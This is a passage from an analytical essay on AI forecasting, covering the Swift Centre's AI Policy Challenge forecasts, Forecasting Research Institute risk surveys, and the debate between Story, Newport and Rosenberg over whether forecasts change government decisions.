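For a "yes", a Chinese lab would have to overtake competitors that are still improving, not just narrow the gap. AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, a smaller gap than two years earlier. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and are still some months behind the best American models. I have found no METR result with a Chinese open model in first place.

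#### Share listings and robots

Newport also asked whether "any, or all" of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would sell shares to the public in 2026. All three needed enormous amounts of money, and forecasters thought the year might be their best chance to raise it before excitement faded or regulation arrived. The argument against all three listing was that investors might not have enough money to buy shares in all of them.

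Newport expected a listing to work as a public audit of the AI business, because listed companies have to disclose their revenue, costs and risks. Investors could then judge whether pursuing AGI was as profitable as many believed.

The question on robots was whether Tesla would deliver its first humanoid Optimus to a paying customer. Newport reported that forecasters were sceptical of mass adoption in 2026 and thought trials inside Tesla's own factories more likely than general sale. But Tesla could deliver one robot to one outside company without either mass adoption or general sale. Newport's larger point was that once a robot costs around $15 an hour to run, businesses would find it hard to justify paying people for the same work. No report of a delivery to a paying customer has turned up.

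### The five Policy Challenge forecasts

In February 2026 the Swift Centre announced the AI Policy Challenge, a competition in which people wrote advice for ministers based on its forecasts. The panel made five forecasts, all about possible events in the following 18 to 24 months, so the last should come due around February 2028. The Swift Centre later wrote that the forecasts were on an open dashboard with the 29 entries. Without the dashboard, only the forecasts' topics are known, along with a few hints from the entries' titles.

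The Centre used the term "autonomy thresholds" for the topic of frontier AI autonomy, and one entry was about AI that exploits security flaws by itself. AISI found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. By late 2026, models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A forecast on this topic depends heavily on the kind of task and the required success rate.

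**Jobs in UK finance and IT.** The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* notes that such tests use precisely specified, self-contained tasks, while real work is often more ambiguous, so there is reason for caution about inferring job losses from the results. It also gives a reason to expect some effect anyway, which is that companies could make much wider use of the AI they already have. Neither point is enough to predict how many jobs will go by early 2028. According to the assessment, the effect will depend on factors including how quickly employers adopt AI, how workers adapt and what governments do.

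**An AI market crash.** One entrant advised on India's exposure to a crash in AI chip shares in 2026 or 2027. The Centre calls the topic "AI Bubble" risks, which covers more than chip makers. A fall in chip shares alone might not count as a "yes", depending on which prices the question covered and how large a drop it required.

One of the Centre's topics was decisions by G20 countries about "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons, which act without a human. A similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *G-20 country fielding fully autonomous lethal weapons* (2025), had a median answer of May 2031. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that this would happen before late April 2029, which implies a lower chance within the Centre's window. However, only 17 people had answered, and a government can decide to build such a weapon years before it fields one.

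*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes how Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon after refusing to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons. American forces were reportedly already using Anthropic's model Claude to help plan strikes in Iran.

**Biological harm.** One entry's title refers to deaths in an outbreak "attributed" to a language model. If the question uses the same word, investigators would have to establish both that people caused the outbreak and that a model helped them. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The higher figure may now be more relevant, because AISI reports that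 models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

### A larger panel's numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its questions from May and June 2026 cover the large-scale risks on which the Centre has no published probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happened, both expert groups gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough chance for the next few years:

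0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

Experts also estimated the chance, in two scenarios, that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
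| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress was more dangerous because it left less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would happen, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules first.

These figures are more useful to a government than a single probability of doom, because they show how much of the risk depends on the speed of progress. But nobody will be able to check most of them for decades. The Centre chose a period of 18 to 24 months for the Policy Challenge to make its questions relevant to decisions. The short period also lets it find out fairly soon whether its forecasters were right.

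In close cases, the answer to a short-term question can depend on its wording. The institute's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because the models were already public.

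One of the institute's questions is similar to the Centre's ransomware forecast. The institute's experts expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it was rapid. The Centre's panel had expected better AI to increase British ransomware reports by only a few per cent. The two panels were forecasting different things, but much of the contrast is probably because criminals had four months to use better AI in the Centre's question, compared with about five years in the institute's.

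## Whether forecasts change decisions in government

Before a forecast reaches a minister, someone has to choose the question, an official has to think the answer matters, and the minister's staff have to let it through. Story and Newport have both written about where this process goes wrong, and they mostly blame forecasters.

### Story's case against internal contests

In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, written around December 2022, Story says that leaders who like the idea of running these for their own staff often ask for his advice, and he nearly always tells them not to do it. People also often ask him why more organisations don't run them. One academic paper blamed bureaucratic politics, leaders with no interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the methods are, but Story suspects that forecasters favour this explanation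 because it suits them.

He argues that a contest is a game that needs players, and players want a fair competition, so the questions must be narrow and leave no room for dispute. His example is whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a certain date. But the organisation wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it, and an accurate answer about the missile helps only a little with that.

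A system that only answers questions also can't give the unprompted warnings that Story values most. The Centre's warning about the Kakhovka dam, for instance, came from a forecaster's comments, not from a question.

Story thinks that a forecasting contest mainly produces information about the contestants. He writes that the Good Judgment Project was a study of people, and that its main discovery was that some of them are consistently accurate. He has hardly heard anyone mention its forecasts since, except in anecdotes about the forecasters. He estimates that a contest costs an organisation at least a six-figure sum, and he thinks most of its staff won't enjoy taking part. A firm with 100,000 employees can cope because it needs only the keenest 100 or so, but a small firm will struggle.

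Story allows two exceptions. A contest can help when people have strong reasons to lie or are too emotional to judge well, as in a disease outbreak, because it penalises them for being wrong. It can also identify good forecasters. He compares this to wrestling at the ancient Olympics. A champion would probably be useful in a war, but shouldn't fight it like a wrestling match. During the pandemic, he says, his superforecaster friends were right early about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, but they shared their views mostly on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings. Nobody scored the group chats, so it is impossible to know how often the same friends were wrong.

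Story admits to "talking my own book" when he offers the Centre's method, a panel working through one big topic, as the alternative. But Samotsvety's forecasters gave similar advice before the Centre existed. Their *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) recommends against internal markets, except for limited uses or questions about the wider economy. It lists poor technology, the difficulty of writing informative questions and social disruption as likely problems. The forecasters were much more confident that the markets fail to catch on than in any explanation for it, whereas Story lists his reasons confidently.

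### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government ran a contest of this kind for several years. In April 2020 it launched Cosmic Bazaar, a website where civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads work on standards for British intelligence analysis, ran the contest.

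Newport writes that the UK "closed its internal forecasting market". "Market" is a loose description of Cosmic Bazaar, which The Economist called a tournament and in which nobody had money at stake. Sasha Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* (2026) confirms that Cosmic Bazaar has ended and adds that its work may restart through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The equivalent American programme for intelligence officers has also closed, as has the public platform INFER, which is now a read-only archive, according to RAND.

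It is unclear when or why Cosmic Bazaar ended. According to INFER (2023), it had 2,000 forecasters in February 2023 and was about to ask them the same questions that INFER was asking, on subjects including AI. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd forecasting software, so at least part of the government was still interested. No resulting contract has turned up.

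Low participation may not have caused the closure. In the first year, 1,300 people made just over 10,000 forecasts, or about eight each, which fits Story's view that few people enjoy forecasting. But around 200 took part regularly each month, twice as many as Story thinks a large employer needs. The closure would be good evidence for his other objections if the government had said the forecasts were not useful, but no such statement has been found. A change of budget or management could also have led to the closure.

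Other governments have tried to start from what officials want to know. Adam Siegel, whose company Cultivate Labs wrote software for the American programme, told Ingber about Glimt, a Swedish site where the public answers questions from Ukrainian officials. He said some of the results go into Ukraine's intelligence analysis. The German think tank Bertelsmann Stiftung holds workshops with officials before writing questions. At one, intelligence officers discussed the future of NATO's eastern flank, and participants then chose indicators to watch, which eventually became forecasting questions. Siegel sells forecasting software, so he is not a neutral source, but these designs do address Story's complaint that contests answer the wrong questions.

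### Newport's diagnosis

Newport wrote *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* for an essay prize on how to turn forecasting into better decisions. Most of his evidence comes from his own years at the Treasury and the Centre, and he sells the kind of help he thinks governments need. Other people's experience supports some of his claims better than the rest.

Newport argues that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and too little time finding out which question matters. He says senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who built AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding good questions more than they wanted probabilities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, also thinks researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers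 use forecasting* (2026). Karger works for one of the research bodies that Newport thinks get too much of the money, which makes his agreement somewhat more persuasive.

But Newport is too dismissive of how questions are worded. The Centre's ransomware report showed that a carelessly worded question can give an official a badly misleading number, even when it is about the right subject.

#### Forty points apart

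Newport claims that numbers are useful mainly because they expose disagreement. People in a policy meeting can all agree that something is "likely" without meaning the same thing. If they have to write down probabilities, two colleagues may discover that they are 40 percentage points apart and need to explain why. He thinks this helps a decision maker more than a slightly more accurate forecast would.

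Philip Tetlock made the same point about language at the Harvard event, saying that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He added that prominent experts have little reason to be more precise, because a wrong number could damage their reputations.

Some support also comes from people who pay for forecasts or have sold them. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, investigated a grant to set up a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the grantmaker spoke to saw the forecasts as a by-product and valued the process, which made people write useful questions, bring disagreements into the open and break their reasoning into steps. In a reply to Newport's essay, a former analyst said the clients who gained most from forecasts had been those who questioned the forecaster's assumptions.

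Newport goes too far when he says that nobody is fighting over single-digit percentages. Suppose a precaution costs £5 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above

5 ÷ 100 = 5%

Forecasts of 63% and 65% lead to the same decision, but a few percentage points matter a great deal for the many unlikely disasters that governments prepare for. In autumn 2022, the Centre's forecast of a nuclear detonation fell from 9% to about 4% in three weeks, and a change of that size would reverse a decision.

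Exposing a disagreement doesn't settle it. If one adviser says 30% and another says 70%, a minister needs a reason to believe one over the other, and a record of past accuracy is a good reason. Newport partly accepts this, writing in a later comment that checking forecasts for accuracy keeps people's incentives honest.

#### Getting past the private office

A minister's private office is the small team of civil servants who control what the minister reads. Newport says that if an official puts a raw percentage into written advice, the private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. If the number gets through, the minister may not know what to do with it. Newport says he worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

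No other official's account of this has turned up, nor any example of advice returned for this reason. The account is plausible, but it describes the departments and ministers that one person knew. Some officials do want predictions. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Harvard audience that she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible after that.

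Newport calls it sad that so many decisions don't depend on how accurately anyone has predicted the world. Jared Peterson, who researches and trains decision-making in high-stakes fields, replied that this is simply how people decide. He thinks people seldom choose between ready-made options by comparing probabilities. They first have to work out what the problem is, what drives it and what they can change, and a bare probability leaves this out. Peterson quoted an interview with Story about Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic. Cummings reportedly found forecasts less useful than explanations of what was going on, which helped people think about their options.

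Newport answered that explaining causes is itself forecasting, and that Cummings had rejected only probabilities given without explanation. Their positions are closer than they seem, since the Centre has always sold explanations along with its probabilities. But if any careful reasoning about the future counts as forecasting, as Newport's definition implies, then almost any good decision can count as a success for forecasting.

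His idea of success raises a similar problem, because nobody outside the department could detect it. He would be satisfied with a better-reasoned memo even if its final advice stayed the same. That may be a real improvement, since the reasoning could reveal a risk that the minister can prepare for.

#### Where the money goes

Newport complains that practically no decision maker reads the research reports that funders have paid for. When he asked dozens of policy officials about them, most laughed and said they had no time, and some had never heard of the platforms. This is weak evidence, because he asked officials he happened to talk to and doesn't say which reports he asked about.

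He also accuses effective altruist organisations, which praise forecasting more than almost anyone, of not using it for their own decisions and grants. One reader pointed to an exception, an animal welfare fund that forecasts the results of its grants. Newport names no organisations, so it is hard to tell how common the exceptions are.

### The AI Policy Challenge

The Centre's AI Policy Challenge was Newport's attempt at a remedy. In Newport's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* (2026) he describes how a central government typically reaches a decision, in eight stages:

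1. Someone identifies an issue.
2. Researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it.
3. Officials begin to follow it.
4. Officials raise it with senior leaders.
5. A leader tells them to ignore it, keep watching or bring options.
6. Officials write up the options and recommend one.
7. The leader decides.
8. Officials draft the law, make the business case or start a consultation.

Newport thinks most AI safety work stops at the second stage, with long reports that leave out the hard parts of putting a policy into practice. He says he has had great success going straight to the sixth or even the eighth stage and giving officials finished advice or a draft law. Officials may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so a finished document saves them work and is harder to misinterpret.

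The competition copied the sixth stage. Entrants received the Centre's five AI forecasts and the reasons for them, chose one forecast, and wrote to a particular political leader as that leader's adviser. They had to offer up to three options, with the risks, costs and means of carrying out each, and recommend one. The four-page template resembled the advice British ministers receive.

The judges of the 29 entries had worked in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy in Britain and the US. Newport singled out a few entries, including one on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons and one arguing for a "sovereign offensive capability pipeline" in response to AI that can hack by itself.

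Newport says policy involves predicting both what the future will probably be like and how much a given action would change it. The Centre supplied the first prediction, but entrants had to make the second themselves. A panel forecast for each option would have tested the second, harder kind of prediction. The Centre also picked the five topics before any minister had asked about them, and Newport criticises other forecasters for something similar.

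The results also can't show that forecasts improve advice, because every entrant had them. The marks would have given some indication if half the entrants had worked without the forecasts and the judges had not known which half.

Newport promised to help the best entrants get their advice to decision makers. No public report since April 2026 shows that an entry reached a minister or changed a policy. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a department that used one would have little reason to announce it. So far, the Challenge has shown only that people will write short policy advice based on forecasts if someone gives them a template.

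### Whether forecasting deserves charitable money

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* mainly complains that forecasting lacks visible results. It estimates that effective altruist donors have spent close to $100 million on forecasting and says they can't point to clearly better decisions as a result. Other causes have visible results, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages or about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. The paper compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans look for problems to solve with it. Donors may reasonably fund something unlikely to work if the benefits could be huge, but they should stop if those benefits don't appear.

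The Founders Pledge grantmaker thought it was too early to judge, but that depends on what the donors were paying for. Forecasting tournaments have had more than a decade since the Good Judgment Project won its contest in 2015, which seems long enough to judge them. Work aimed directly at decision makers mostly began in the last few years, and the Centre started only in 2022.

In his reply, Newport agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. He would keep some funding, in the hundreds of thousands, for core public platforms such as Metaculus. But he argued that forecasting can improve institutions' decisions, citing the Centre's work for AI labs and a minister's team, and a secondment he had not yet started. These examples show that important people want the Centre's help, but not that anyone decided differently because of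 it.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, said the institute had informed AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs before it builds or releases more capable models. He said it had also advised senior American national security officials. He couldn't share many details of either.

One of his examples is easier to check. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI would soon get top marks on most existing tests. They also found that progress on those tests did little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited applications for grants to build better tests. It cited the tournament in its public announcement, and the institute was told that the forecasts had played a part in the decision. This is the best documented case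 in the debate of a forecast changing a decision. But Coefficient Giving is a charitable funder that already supported the institute, so the case is weak evidence of how a government department would respond.

Rosenberg also pointed out that major reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report, cite the institute's research, and that the institute has presented to government agencies. This counts against Newport's claim that practically nobody in government pays attention to such research, although a citation doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Rosenberg thought the institute should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. But he admitted that most attempts to evaluate such organisations had disappointed him, so the comparison suggests only that proof of impact is often lacking, not that the institute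 has had any.

He acknowledged that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the impact of forecasting research was still far from what he had long hoped for. He was unsure whether it would have enough impact in future. He expected AI to make good forecasts over 100 times cheaper, and to let officials ask their exact question and add confidential documents. That would ease Story's worry about cost, but someone would still have to think of the right question.

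A forecaster for the Centre asked why the *AI 2027* scenario didn't count as a success, since it had changed the public debate and, the forecaster thought, the US vice president had read it. Even if the vice president did read it, that doesn't show that it changed a decision, but the example fits Story's argument. *AI 2027* reached a large audience as a detailed narrative about how events might unfold, and a list of probabilities would probably not have done so.

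Coefficient Giving has since closed its dedicated forecasting fund, which gave out $15.9 million in 2025, according to one commenter. Forecasting projects can presumably still apply to its other funds, where they would compete with other kinds of projects. The post's author expects funding of at least $5 million a year to continue.

The strongest claims in this debate are the hardest to test because the evidence is confidential. Rosenberg said the institute shares its private case studies with its funders, who can judge them, but not with the public. Neither Newport nor Rosenberg has published the question a government client asked, the forecast it received or the option it had favoured beforehand. Without knowing which option the client had favoured, even its sincere thanks wouldn't be enough to show that the forecast made a difference. A department could release all three details a few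 years later, once the decision was no longer sensitive.

An experiment could get around some of the secrecy. In the same discussion, a researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of what social science studies will find, said they were planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. If only some decision makers receive forecasts, researchers can compare the two groups' choices without anyone revealing a minister's private advice.
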